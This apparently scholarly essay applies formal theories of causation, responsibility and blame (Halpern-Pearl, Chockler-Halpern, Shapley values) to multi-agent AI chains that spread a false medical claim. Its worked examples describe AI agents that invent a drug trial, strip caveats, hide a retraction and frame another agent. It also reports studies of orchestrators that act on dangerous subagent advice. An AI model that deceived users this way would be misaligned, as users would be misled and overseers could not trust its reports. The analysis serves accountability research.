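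When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was present 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time. The researchers tested remedies on only one orchestrator, and hiding the labels helped most consistently. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three software toolkits tested. This may be because proof gave the orchestrator more reason to rely on the labels, even though a genuine label only identifies the subagent and does not make its claim true.

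### When credulity is a fault of its own

An agent is not at fault merely because it believed something false. The partner in the grid game had to choose a cell and had no other source of information, so it could reasonably rely on the intermediary. If it learned after each round what its cell had been worth, it would have had grounds for suspicion from the second round on.

An agent is at fault for believing a claim if it could have checked the claim and had reason to. An overseer should check even without a specific reason for doubt, because checking is its job. Smith and colleagues tested overseers that could open documents showing why they should reject a request. When these overseers approved the request, they failed at their task, whether or not the other agent had lied.

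The orchestrators are a less clear case. An agent with two conflicting answers has to choose one, and it can choose wrongly without being careless. Preferring the stronger model's answer is sensible if nothing else distinguishes the two. That preference is harder to defend once the orchestrator has received evidence about the particular claim from another agent. With one toolkit, however, a safer answer reached the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks, compared with 66% for another. Before blaming the orchestrator for ignoring the safer answer, an investigator would have to confirm that the toolkit delivered it.

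More suspicion can reduce correct answers as well as false ones. Yan and colleagues added three observers to the discussion who had seen none of the story. Majorities for the deceiver's location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell, because the observers doubted both witnesses and could not tell which was right. This is an improvement if a wrong answer is much worse than none, as it may be for a patient deciding whether to take a drug, but a poor result if the user needs an answer and the evidence for it is available.

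Checking also takes time, and it has to happen before an agent acts. In one of the toolkits Mao and colleagues tested, requiring a check before any action raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. When all four subagents had answered and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk still spread in 13% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 57% if it did so afterwards.

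In variant 1, a summariser that sees only the producer's message has much the same excuse as the partner in the grid game. A relay with a search tool has a weaker excuse. If the operator expects it to check medical claims, a relay that doesn't look for the trial is careless but not deceptive.

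## Which messages caused the false belief

An agent with a good excuse for passing on a falsehood may still have caused the user to believe it. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls this but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm.

The test is too coarse for variant 1. Let P be 1 if the producer sends its invented claim and 0 if it stays silent. Let S and R be 1 if the summariser and the relay pass on what they receive and 0 if they stay silent. Whether the user ends up with the false belief is then

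B = P × S × R

All three variables were 1, so B was 1. Setting any one of them to 0 makes B 0, so all three agents pass the test, even though one invented the trial and the others only copied the claim.

In other cases the but-for test identifies no cause. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test.

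### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, developed a definition of actual causes that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. One or more acts are a cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

1. The acts and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the acts had been different and some set of other variables, possibly empty, had kept the values they actually had.
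3. No smaller part of this group of acts meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. X stands for the acts, x′ for their alternative values, W for the variables held fixed, w for their actual values, and ¬φ for the absence of the outcome.

Holding variables fixed solves the problem with the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on it in the same way. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

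Earlier versions also allowed variables to take values they did not have, which produced some strange results. Suppose a candidate beats a rival by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the contest would have been close enough for the rival's two voters to matter. The earlier versions therefore counted votes *against* the winner as causes of the victory. The modified version does not count them, because those eight voters did not switch.

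In variant 1, the modified definition gives the same result as the but-for test. The producer sent its claim and the user formed the false belief, which meets the first condition. Setting P to 0 gives B = 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 without holding anything else fixed, which meets the second. A single act has no smaller part, which meets the third. The same reasoning applies to the summariser and the relay. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under the modified definition, which can add others.

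### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act came to deciding the outcome alone. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this act alone. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before a single vote decides the election, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, and its degree is 1.

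For the modified definition, *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) calculates the degree of responsibility slightly differently. It takes the number of variables in the smallest cause that includes the act, adds the number of variables held fixed, and divides 1 by the total. This also gives 1/6 in the unanimous election, because six voters would have to switch together to change the winner.

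The measure solves the problem variant 4 posed for tests that change one act at a time. If one surviving qualification would have made the user doubt the claim, each agent has a degree of 1. If it would have taken two, an agent's choice would have mattered only if one other agent had kept its qualification, so k is 1 and each agent's degree is 1/2. If it would have taken all three, k is 2 and each degree is 1/3.

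These degrees need not add up to 1. In variant 1 they add up to 3, because each agent could have prevented the false belief. Dividing the outcome into shares requires another tool, such as the Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so a degree of 1 means that the outcome depended on the act, not that the agent deceived anyone.

Halpern himself calls the measure naive, because it counts changes without regard to their size. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them between candidates, and another controls one vote. If both support the winner, the second voter gets a degree of 1/2, because one change to how the first voter splits the votes would make the single vote decisive. Possible remedies include weighting the variables or counting how many different changes would make an act decisive.

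### Two producers with the same claim

Suppose a second producer independently invents the same trial, and either message is enough for the summariser. This is overdetermination, where each of several acts would have sufficed. The equation becomes

B = max(P₁, P₂) × S × R

If either producer alone had stayed silent, B would still be max(0, 1) × 1 × 1 = 1. Neither message therefore passes the but-for test, even if we hold other variables fixed. If both producers had stayed silent, B would be 0, so the two messages together are a cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The summariser and the relay each still have a degree of 1.

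The two agents that copied the claim therefore score higher than the two that invented it. This order is correct for prevention, since either copying agent could have stopped the falsehood on its own and neither inventing agent could, but it would be absurd to rank their guilt the same way.

The result also depends on how the summariser combines what it receives. If it passes on the claim only when both producers agree, min(P₁, P₂) replaces max(P₁, P₂) in the equation. Either producer could then have prevented the false belief by staying silent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Requiring agreement is a sensible safeguard, but when it fails, both producers have a higher degree of responsibility than they would under the max rule for the same messages.

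The degrees also depend on whether the producers acted independently. Suppose either message was enough to cause the false belief, but the second producer only copied the first. If the first producer had stayed silent, neither message would have been sent, so the first has a degree of 1 and the second a degree of 0.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, tested methods of assigning responsibility on simulated robot accidents, including some in which either of two commands was enough to cause the accident. In those cases, each command's true degree of responsibility was 1/2. They measured a method's error by adding up the differences between the degrees it reported and the true ones. A method that removes one command at a time had an error of 1, because the accident still happens whichever command it removes, so it gives both commands a degree of 0. Their own method, which applies the modified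 Halpern-Pearl definition, made no error.

### A relay that ignores the summary

Now suppose that the producer and the summariser act as in variant 1, but the relay discards the summary and makes up its own claim that the drug works. If it had not done so, it would have forwarded the summary. This is preemption, in which one act produces the outcome before another can. Let I be 1 if the relay invents a claim, and F be 1 if it forwards the summary:

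F = P × S × (1 − I)

B = max(I, F)

In the actual case P, S and I are all 1, so F = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and B = max(1, 0) = 1. Setting I to 0 changes F to 1, so B remains 1. Setting P or S to 0 leaves I at 1, so B also remains 1, and therefore no act passes the but-for test.

The Halpern-Pearl definition allows us to hold F at 0, because the summary did not reach the user. Setting I to 0 then gives B = 0, so the relay's invention is a cause of the false belief. The earlier messages are not causes, because while I is 1, B is 1 whatever the producer and the summariser do. Changing both the producer's message and the relay's invention would prevent the false belief, but this pair fails the definition's third condition, because the relay's invention is a cause on its own. The producer and the summariser therefore have a degree of responsibility of 0, even though the producer invented a trial.

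The relay's degree of responsibility depends on how it is counted. Chockler and Halpern count only variables whose values change, and F stays at 0, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Alechina and colleagues also count variables held fixed, which gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also get 1/2 if they exclude unrealistic situations, here one where the relay has a summary but neither forwards it nor writes anything else. But that situation is realistic if the relay may decline to answer. Du and Chen avoid the issue by first removing every message whose effect never reached the outcome, which leaves only the relay's invention, with a degree of 1.

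An investigator has to know that the relay ignored the summary to reach any of these results. Halpern stresses that a model can identify the preempting cause only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which cause was at work. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. In the chain, it might be whether the reply names a hospital that doesn't appear in the summary. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that several supposed counterexamples to an earlier version of the definition each fit two different stories, and that adding variables separates the stories and gives the intuitive answer in each.

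If the relay's invention has the same wording as the summary, the messages alone can't show which of the two caused the false belief. Du and Chen built pairs of accidents with identical command records. In one accident of each pair, both commands took effect, while in the other, a lockout stopped the second command. Any method that uses only the record must give the same verdict on both accidents, so it gets one wrong.

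### A checker that stays silent

An agent can also cause a false belief by doing nothing. Suppose the operator adds a checker that can warn the user, and let C be 1 if it does. In variant 1 the equation becomes

B = P × S × R × (1 − C)

The checker stayed silent, so C was 0 and B was 1. If the checker had spoken, C would have been 1 and B would have been 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The checker's silence is therefore a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, like a doctor's failure to treat a patient.

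If two checkers both stay silent and either could have prevented the false belief, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Adding careless checkers therefore doesn't reduce each checker's responsibility, but adding a second independent liar halves the first liar's. If the user would heed a warning only when both checkers gave it, each checker's degree would fall to 1/2.

If omissions can be causes, an investigator must decide whose omissions count. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom forgets to treat the patient assigned to him. The other 99 do not treat the patient either. Similarly, many agents on the operator's servers might have been able to warn the user. The investigator can leave the unassigned agents out of the causal model, but doing so already assumes who was supposed to act.

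Du and Chen include an omission only if the agent had a registered duty to act. They also ran a team of language-model agents on school maths problems. Three solvers worked out answers, and an aggregator had a duty to combine them by a fixed rule. In 138 of 145 failures, the solver that made the mistake and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator could have prevented the failure by doing its duty.

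### Silence or faithful copying

Judging whether an agent caused something always means comparing what it did with an alternative. The relay in variant 1 is a full cause if the alternative is silence, because R = 0 gives B = 0. But it copied the message faithfully, so it made no difference if the alternative is faithful copying.

For each alternative, the table shows which agents could have prevented the false belief on their own by switching to it. This assumes that a single caveat or a mention of the retraction would have made the user doubt the claim, and later agents would have passed it on. For the producer, faithful copying means accurately reporting what it found.

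| Variant | Silence | Faithful copying | Reporting everything it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The producer invents the trial | All three agents | The producer | The producer |
| 2. The summariser drops the caveats | All three agents | The summariser | The summariser |
| 3. The relay hides the retraction | All three agents | The summariser | The summariser and the relay |
| 4. Each agent removes one qualification | All three agents | All three agents | All three agents |

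To find where a check could have stopped the falsehood, a developer should ask, for each agent, what would have happened if it had sent nothing. Comparing each agent with one that copies its input faithfully shows which agents changed the content, but it misses the relay in variant 3, which knew about the retraction. Comparing each agent with one that reports everything it knows identifies that relay, but this standard may be too strict for a summariser whose job is to leave things out.

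One way to narrow the choice is to consider what the agent could do. Halpern discusses a case from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first factory can only switch its discharge on or off, the second is not a cause, because the first factory's 15 units are enough alone and the second's 13 are not. If the first can choose any amount, the second is also a cause under the version of the definition in that article, because if the first had discharged only 4 units, the second's 13 would have determined whether the injury occurred. Halpern suggests that the model should include the options each defendant really had.

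For a relay that can only forward a message or withhold it, the right comparison is silence. A relay that can also search and add warnings has more options. If a relay must forward everything, it has no alternative, and its copying is a background condition. But identifying a relay's options is not enough to show that a faithful relay didn't cause the false belief. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that *some* alternative would have prevented the outcome, so a relay that could have prevented it by staying silent is a cause even if it copied the message accurately.

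### Norms and duties

Halpern therefore describes an extension, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that ranks possible situations by how normal they are and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" may refer to what usually happens, what morality requires or what people have agreed. In the hospital, it is normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient and abnormal for another doctor to step in, so only the assigned doctor's failure to treat the patient is a cause.

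In a chain, an agent's assigned duties could determine which of its possible actions rank as more normal. If the operator tells the relay to forward every summary unchanged, forwarding is more normal than silence, and the relay in variant 1 is no longer a cause. If the operator tells it to verify medical claims, verifying is more normal than blind forwarding, and the relay is a cause again, provided that a search would have shown that the claim was invented. The law uses standards in a similar way. If a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, the circumstances of the crash count as the cause, but a belt below the standard may itself count as a cause.

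A technical argument also supports including norms. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. The same equations describe a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone. Most people call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but do not say that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Something other than the equations must explain the difference.

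Norms can also make one agent's status as a cause depend on another's motives. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's act legally counts as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob drops the cigarette maliciously. On this rule, the careless summariser in variant 3 would be a cause if the relay merely overlooked the retraction notice, but not if the relay forwarded the claim to mislead the user, even though the summariser did the same thing in both cases.

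Critics can fairly object that this brings moral judgement into what should be a factual question. An investigator who already blames the relay can choose the alternative that makes it a cause, and then cite causation as a reason to blame it. Halpern concedes that normality gives the modeller enough freedom to reject any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He answers that law and psychology limit which rankings are reasonable. This answer is weaker for AI agents, because there are few settled conventions about what a relay should do. The operator's instructions are the obvious substitute, but an operator could then shield its relays from causal responsibility by telling them never to check anything.

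Du and Chen instead assess causation and duty separately. They compute causal degrees by asking what would have happened without each message, then determine whether each agent broke a duty. When they changed only the standard of duty, the causal degrees stayed the same, but the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Their method can report that a relay was a full cause, broke no duty and was a conduit.

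The separation is incomplete, because removing a message amounts to comparing it with silence, and which omissions the model includes depends on the registered duties. But the separation shows readers where someone made a judgement about duty, so they can dispute that judgement.

Checking whether an agent followed its own duties also protects it from others that try to frame it. Suppose a relay lies to users only when it sees an accurate message from a particular producer. Without that message, the user would not have been misled, so the producer is a but-for cause with a degree of 1. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which an agent used tricks of this kind. The innocent agent was a full cause in every incident but was never culpable under their method, because it had followed its own duties.

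### The NESS test

Lawyers can handle overdetermination with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Wright developed from an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without the act.

With two independent producers, there are two smallest sufficient sets:

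- the first producer's claim, the summariser's message and the relay's message
- the second producer's claim, the summariser's message and the relay's message

Each of the four messages is a necessary element of at least one set, so all four are causes. The test doesn't give degrees, but we can work them out from the sets. Preventing the false belief requires breaking both sets. Removing either the summariser's message or the relay's does this, so each has a degree of 1. The only other minimal way is to remove both producers' claims, so each of those has a degree of 1/2.

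A model is monotone if an additional event can never prevent the outcome. To fit a checker into such a model, Du and Chen treat its silence as the event. They prove that in monotone models an act passes the NESS test exactly when it is a cause, or part of one, under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. An investigator can therefore present a Halpern-Pearl result to a court in terms that lawyers already use.

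Preemption is a harder case because the test does not define "sufficient". In an example Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela would die either way.

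The relay that ignored the summary raises the same difficulty, because the producer's and summariser's messages would have been enough to mislead the user if the relay had not written its own claim. Causal models settle such cases by using equations to specify what leads to what. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) therefore formulates a version of the NESS test within causal models and gives conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition.

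### The cost of computing causes

Finding which messages caused a false belief can require testing many combinations of them. The number of possible combinations grows from seven for three messages to more than a million for 20. Halpern shows that even deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve such problems in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

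Du and Chen search through all combinations of the candidate messages. This took 0.92 seconds with 8 messages, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14, so the time roughly doubled with each additional message. At that rate, 20 messages would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days.

Simple structures are much easier to analyze. Alechina and colleagues prove that an investigator can find causes in polynomial time in monotone models of team plans, which is not guaranteed in general. Computing degrees of responsibility remains hard in these models, but it also takes only polynomial time if every step depends on one fixed combination of earlier steps, with no substitutes. A chain like the one in variant 1 has this structure however long it is. Adding a second producer whose message can replace the first's breaks the structure, so the difficulty comes from alternative routes to the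 same outcome more than from length.

The equations may be harder to write than to solve, because a log records what the relay did with the summary it received but not what it would have done with a different one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a way to estimate this by rerunning a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

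## Dividing blame by knowledge and contribution

In variant 1, the summariser and the relay have the same degree of responsibility as the producer, although they only copied a claim that it invented. Chockler and Halpern take account of what each agent knew by defining a degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected when it acted:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

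The sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible beforehand. Pr(s) is the probability the agent gave s, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility its act would have in s. Situations can differ in the facts, such as whether the trial exists, and in how things work, such as whether the relay checks claims.

Suppose the summariser in variant 1 thought there was a 10% chance that the claim was false. If it is false, the summariser is fully responsible for the user's false belief, because it could have prevented the belief by staying silent. If the claim is true, there is no false belief to be responsible for. The summariser's degree of blame is therefore

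0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

A producer that knew its claim was false and expected the others to pass it on has a degree of blame of 1. So does the relay in variant 3, if it took the retraction to mean that the drug does not work. A more careful relay might reason that a retraction only removes evidence and still give the drug a 30% chance of working. Its degree of blame for the false belief would then be 0.7, but its degree of blame for leaving the user more confident than the evidence justifies would still be 1. An investigator therefore has to specify the outcome before calculating blame.

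An agent can be fully responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Exactly one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of blame would have been 0.

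An agent's degree of blame also depends on what it expects other agents to do. A producer that lies but expects a checker to stop half of lies has a degree of blame of 0.5. If there is no checker, but the producer thinks there is a 50% chance that a second producer is independently inventing the same claim, its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In both cases the producer is as dishonest as one that expects to succeed alone, so a low degree of blame does not show that an agent is honest.

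### What the agent should have known

If blame depends on an agent's actual beliefs, a credulous agent receives little of it. A summariser that never doubts anything has a degree of blame of 0 for every falsehood it passes on. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that the drug is dangerous for people with that condition. The patient dies. Given what the doctor believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the similar case of a drunk driver who believed it was perfectly safe to drive.

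In variant 2, the summariser read that the claim rested on one unreplicated trial of 40 patients. If only 30% of drugs with such weak evidence work, a competent reader would have given the unqualified claim a 70% chance of being false. The summariser's degree of blame is therefore 0.7 by this standard, even if it was 90% sure that the claim was true. In variant 1, nothing in the producer's message revealed the invention, so the summariser's degree of blame may stay at 0.1 unless its job included looking for the trial.

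This standard also suits AI agents because a log can show what information reached an agent, but not what it believed. Investigators still have to decide how much more information the agent should have looked for.

Chockler and Halpern mention that some legal theories instead consider what a person believed after acting. The doctor would probably suspect the drug once the patient had died, which would raise his degree of blame. In a chain, this would mean judging a relay by a retraction notice that arrived after it had replied. That seems unfair if the question is whether the relay should have replied, but the notice would matter if the relay could still have corrected its answer.

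### What it would have cost to act differently

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed another measure in 2018, called blameworthiness. It depends on how far the agent believed it could change the probability of the outcome, and at what cost. In the slightly simplified version that Friedenberg and Halpern give, one first compares the agent's act a with an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

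The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N, which must be larger than the cost of any option, determines how much costs matter. The larger N is, the less an alternative's high cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose the relay believes that forwarding a summary leaves the user with a false belief 40% of the time. Searching for the trial first would reduce this to 10% and cost 2 units more. Declining to answer would reduce it to zero but cost 6 units more, because the user would get no help. With N = 10, the results are

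- searching: 0.3 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.24
- declining: 0.4 × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.16

The relay's blameworthiness is 0.24, and its main fault is that it did not search. If a search cost 9 units more, the value for searching would fall to 0.03. The relay's blameworthiness would then be 0.16, and its main fault would be that it answered at all.

How much we blame an agent depends partly on the time, effort or harm to itself that changing the outcome would have involved. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that we would not blame someone who could have changed the outcome only by giving up their life. For an AI agent, the burdens are mostly its operator's, such as expense and delay, so the operator's priorities partly determine how blameworthy the agent is.

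Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, propose learning the probabilities, and if necessary the costs, from records of past decisions instead of having an expert set them. To infer what outcomes are worth, they assume that decision-makers choose an option more often the higher its expected value. That assumption is plausible for a competent person but risky for a relay. If the relay has rarely searched, the method would infer that searching has a low expected value, which would reduce the relay's blame for not searching.

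Blameworthiness also gives a strange result when each of several agents does enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose two producers tell the same lie, each knowing that the other will, and either message alone would mislead the user. Each has a degree of blame of 1/2 but a blameworthiness of 0, because neither could have changed the probability of the false belief by staying silent.

### When a group is more blameworthy than its members

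Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each is nearly certain that ten others will overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die. The group is clearly to blame, yet each fisherman's own blameworthiness is close to 0, and their beliefs are hard to criticise because they were correct.

To solve this, they keep the formula for blameworthiness but compare what happened with what the fishermen could have brought about together, for instance by lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors. The burden of acting differently includes the effort of coordinating. The group is therefore hardly blameworthy if no two fishermen speak the same language, but very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on fines. The beliefs in the calculation can be those of one member or those that society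 considers reasonable, so the account does not require a group mind.

The group's blameworthiness can then be divided among its members. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, so it fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100n, to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, and that changing her own vote would cost her another 2,000. The table shows how the results change for members who voted the same way but had different beliefs or costs.

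| The member's beliefs and costs | Whole group | That member |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |

In every row, the group is far more blameworthy than the member. When pressure is less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls, but the member's rises slightly, because her own vote matters more when she has less influence over the others.

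Variant 4 resembles the fishermen's case if the user begins to doubt only when at least two qualifications survive. An agent that expects both of the others to cut theirs can reasonably think that its own cut makes no difference. A shared rule to keep any mention of the trial's size and lack of replication would have prevented the false belief with almost no effort. But the three agents have no chance to agree on such a rule, so as a group they may be hardly more blameworthy than the fishermen who speak different languages. If the group also includes the developer, who could have put the rule in every agent's instructions, the group is very blameworthy.

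### Dividing the outcome into shares

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blameworthiness with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount that its arrival adds:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain agent i. Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what the group achieves, which in this case is the harm it causes. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before agent i.

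Suppose the user is misled only if a producer overstates the evidence and a checker stays silent. Then v is 1 for the two together and 0 for either alone. Whichever agent joins first adds 0, and the other adds 1. Each order has probability 1/2, so each agent has a Shapley value of 1/2. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because either alone could have prevented the false belief.

These numbers serve different purposes, so they don't conflict. A developer deciding where to stop falsehoods needs the degree of responsibility, which shows that fixing either agent would have been enough. Someone dividing a bill for damages needs shares that add up to the whole. The law sometimes uses both ideas in one case. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. Friedenberg and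 Halpern expect degrees of blameworthiness to matter in this second step. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley values fit some earlier court decisions in cases where each wrongdoer's act affected how much damage the later ones did.

The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing blame that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. And if an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first case. The philosopher David Cooper would presumably have rejected the first condition, because he compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a particular portion of it.

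As with degrees of responsibility, a larger share does not mean greater guilt. When two producers independently invent the same trial and either message is enough for the summariser, the Shapley values are 1/12 for each producer and 5/12 each for the summariser and the relay. The producers' shares are small because adding a producer changes the outcome only if the summariser and the relay have already joined and the other producer has not.

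### Rules that blame too much or too little

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare five rules for blaming the members of a team. The total to divide is the difference between the best result the team could have achieved and its actual result. The rules are:

- **Marginal contribution** blames an agent for the improvement it could have made alone.
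- **The Shapley value** is the average just described, applied to the improvement each group could have made.
- **The Banzhaf index** also averages what an agent adds to groups of the others, but gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have improved.
- **Average participation**, their own rule, divides each group's possible improvement equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over all groups.

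Variant 4 shows how much these rules differ. Let the total harm be 1. The table gives the total blame each rule assigns to the three agents, depending on how many qualifications would have had to reach the user for them to doubt the claim. The last column gives a general property of each rule.

| Rule | One | Two | Three | Can an agent's blame rise when it improves the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
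| Marginal contribution | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not ruled out |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | Only if the improvement changes which agents can make a difference |

Marginal contribution assigns the agents too much blame when each could have prevented the false belief alone, and none when prevention would have taken two of them. The Banzhaf index assigns too much when exactly two were needed. Average participation never assigns too much, but it assigns less blame when prevention would have required more coordination. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same patterns in a simulation with four agents.

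Only the Shapley value always assigns exactly the right total, but it can penalise an agent for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this if it also assigns the full total, treats equal contributors equally and never blames an agent that makes no difference. Their proof uses a small game, retold here as a case of deception. Suppose a producer's crude invention causes 2 units of harm, and either the producer or the relay could have prevented all of it. They are equal contributors, so each gets 1 unit of blame. If the producer instead exaggerates more subtly, the harm falls to 1.1 units, but the relay can no longer detect the problem. The relay therefore gets no blame, and the producer's blame rises from 1 unit to 1.1, even though it did less harm.

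A similar effect appeared in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent got the best results when it correctly predicted its partner's behaviour, but the Shapley and Banzhaf rules did not assign it the least blame in that case. An operator who uses Shapley values to decide which agents to replace could therefore favour a worse checker. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing compensation for a past harm than to rewarding agents for improving.

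All five rules base blame only on results, and Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with ordinary duties. They imagine a crash between a driver who ignored a stop sign and a driver who obeyed every law. If only the second driver could have avoided the crash, and only by speeding, that driver gets more of the blame under rules of this kind. A relay told to forward every summary unchanged is like the second driver if it could have protected the user only by disobeying. An investigator would have to check the relay's duties separately, as Du and Chen do.

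### Uncertain evidence and partial information

These calculations require knowing how each agent tends to behave, but an investigator usually has to estimate this from limited records. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, relying on a single best estimate typically put too much blame on at least one agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their remedy is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator computes an agent's blame under every pattern of behaviour the evidence allows and assigns the lowest figure. As long as the true pattern is among them, no agent gets more blame than it would if the investigator knew which pattern was true.

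The drawback is that agents get less blame in total as the evidence gets worse, which weakens the incentive to behave well. This could also tempt an operator to keep poor logs, since every gap in them allows another innocent explanation.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses an average instead of the minimum. Its method samples possible versions of the unknown circumstances, weighted by how well each fits the record, and averages an agent's degree of responsibility over them. If the relay is equally likely to have received the retraction notice or not, and its degree would be 1 if it had and 0 if it had not, the average is 1/2 and the minimum is 0. The average is a better estimate but protects less well against unfair blame. The method also searches for causes within a fixed computing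 budget, and it nearly always came closer to the correct degrees than simpler searches did. But when the record contained too little information about the circumstances, even unlimited computing could not guarantee a good estimate.

Agents that act on partial information cause a further problem, because changing one agent's act changes what the others see and do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine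 and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

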